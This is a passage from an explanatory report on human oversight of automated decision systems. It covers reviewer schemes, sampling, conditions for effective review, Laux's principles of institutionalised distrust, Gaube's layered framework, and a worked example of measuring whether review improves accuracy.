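| One reviewer decides | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 84 | about 88 | 89.6% |
| Both reviewers have to agree to override | 36 | about 2 | 93.4% |

Letting either reviewer override the system catches the most errors but makes decisions less accurate than no review. Requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding works best here because correct outputs are much more common than errors. If missing an error is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, a hospital may still prefer to let either reviewer flag a case.

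These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice they see the same file and machine output, so they will share some mistakes and gain less from working as a pair. Each may also assume that the other is being careful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, identified this risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers. Second readings are common in medicine and aviation, but the agency would have to pay for twice as much review.

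Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited in the TechDispatch found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the Polish job centres, an auditor can't interpret that figure without working out the right answer in a sample of cases.

Reviewing a sample of decisions costs much less than reviewing all of them, but it finds mistakes after they have caused harm, and people outside the sample get no help unless the organisation follows up. The Supervisor recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

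Outcome feedback has had mixed effects on accuracy in experiments with people who use algorithms. It lowered accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment and improved it in only one of Ahn and colleagues' two experiments.

### What the organisation has to provide

None of these checks helps a reviewer who can't change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Many of the measures in the Supervisor's TechDispatch correspond to one of them:

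| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the outcome | The stop button doesn't work | Let her override the system without fear of punishment |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it | She can't interpret the score | Train her on examples of the system's failures |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that her mind wanders | Give her enough time and decent working conditions |
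| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm | She only wants to meet her target | Put people's rights ahead of speed and profit |

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what she does. If they are right, an organisation that denies its reviewers the time or information to do their job can't fairly blame them for the results. Elish makes the same complaint about moral crumple zones.

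Sterz and colleagues' conditions are better for explaining why review failed than for predicting whether it will work. A reviewer meets the knowledge condition if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. So if a well-meaning reviewer with plenty of time and authority still makes decisions worse, Sterz and colleagues can say she must have lacked knowledge. That may be true, but an agency can't tell in advance how much knowledge is enough without testing her.

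The evidence for the employer's measures is patchy. The Supervisor cites research on running industrial plants, in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. But the doctors in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training and still missed many errors.

Another approach is to assume that reviewers will sometimes fail and to design the institution accordingly. Johann Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from democratic theory, in which people can reasonably trust a government because courts, elections and public scrutiny limit what bad officials can do. The TechDispatch lists Laux's six principles:

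- Organisations justify in a report why they need the system, much as Green proposes.
- Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- Several people or bodies share decisions about oversight.
- Each overseer has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge the results in court.
- Organisations publish how oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

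Under rotation, an overseer may have to leave just as she learns how the system fails. Shared decisions take longer and can make it unclear who is responsible. Laux doesn't claim that the principles would remove the risks of AI, and the Supervisor warns that they may not work in an organisation whose norms are biased. In the study of recruiters and bankers by Gaudeul and colleagues, staff put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and a second colleague with the same priorities wouldn't have changed much.

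Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct an AI's report about one patient, a developer would watch for a decline in the AI's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer would make sure the hospital met its legal duties. This division seems sensible given the heart-sound study, in which few doctors said unprompted that the AI was failing. A developer with results from every doctor would be much more likely to notice.

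Applying the framework means checking, at each layer, whether overseers have the right information, can notice and interpret it, and can act on it in time. Gaube and colleagues turned these checks into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found gaps, such as unclear responsibilities in hiring, but didn't test whether organisations that fill in the template prevent more harm. They list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem.

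### How to find out whether review helps

An agency can measure the effect of its reviewers if it saves the system's output before anyone sees it, saves the reviewer's decision, and then establishes the right answer independently. The people who establish it shouldn't know what the system or the reviewer decided, or they may anchor on it too. Suppose the agency does this for 2,000 randomly chosen claims:

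| | Reviewer's final decision right | Reviewer's final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 1,746 | 54 | 1,800 |
| System wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,826** | **174** | **2,000** |

Review raises accuracy from 90% to 91.3%. The correction rate is 40% (80 of the system's 200 errors) and the false override rate is 3% (54 of its 1,800 correct decisions), so review prevents a net 26 errors. If each claim takes ten minutes to review, the 2,000 claims take 333 hours, or nearly 13 hours for each error prevented. The agency can ask whether those hours would do more good elsewhere, for example in helping people to appeal. It should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

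The sample has to be large because errors are rare. To estimate a correction rate to within about ten percentage points, the agency needs roughly 100 wrong outputs. If the system is 95% accurate, that means checking about 2,000 claims. The agency can find errors faster by sampling more of the claims where the system's confidence was low, but it then has to weight the results to reflect all claims.

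To test a traffic light or a second reviewer, the agency can introduce either one for a random half of its claims and compare the two halves. Random assignment also helps where some of the right answers never become known, as in bail decisions.

The agency should keep separate figures on appeals: how many people it refused, how many of them appealed, how many won and how long they waited. It should also check a random sample of unappealed refusals for errors. When it finds a wrong refusal, it can pay the claimant without waiting for an appeal.
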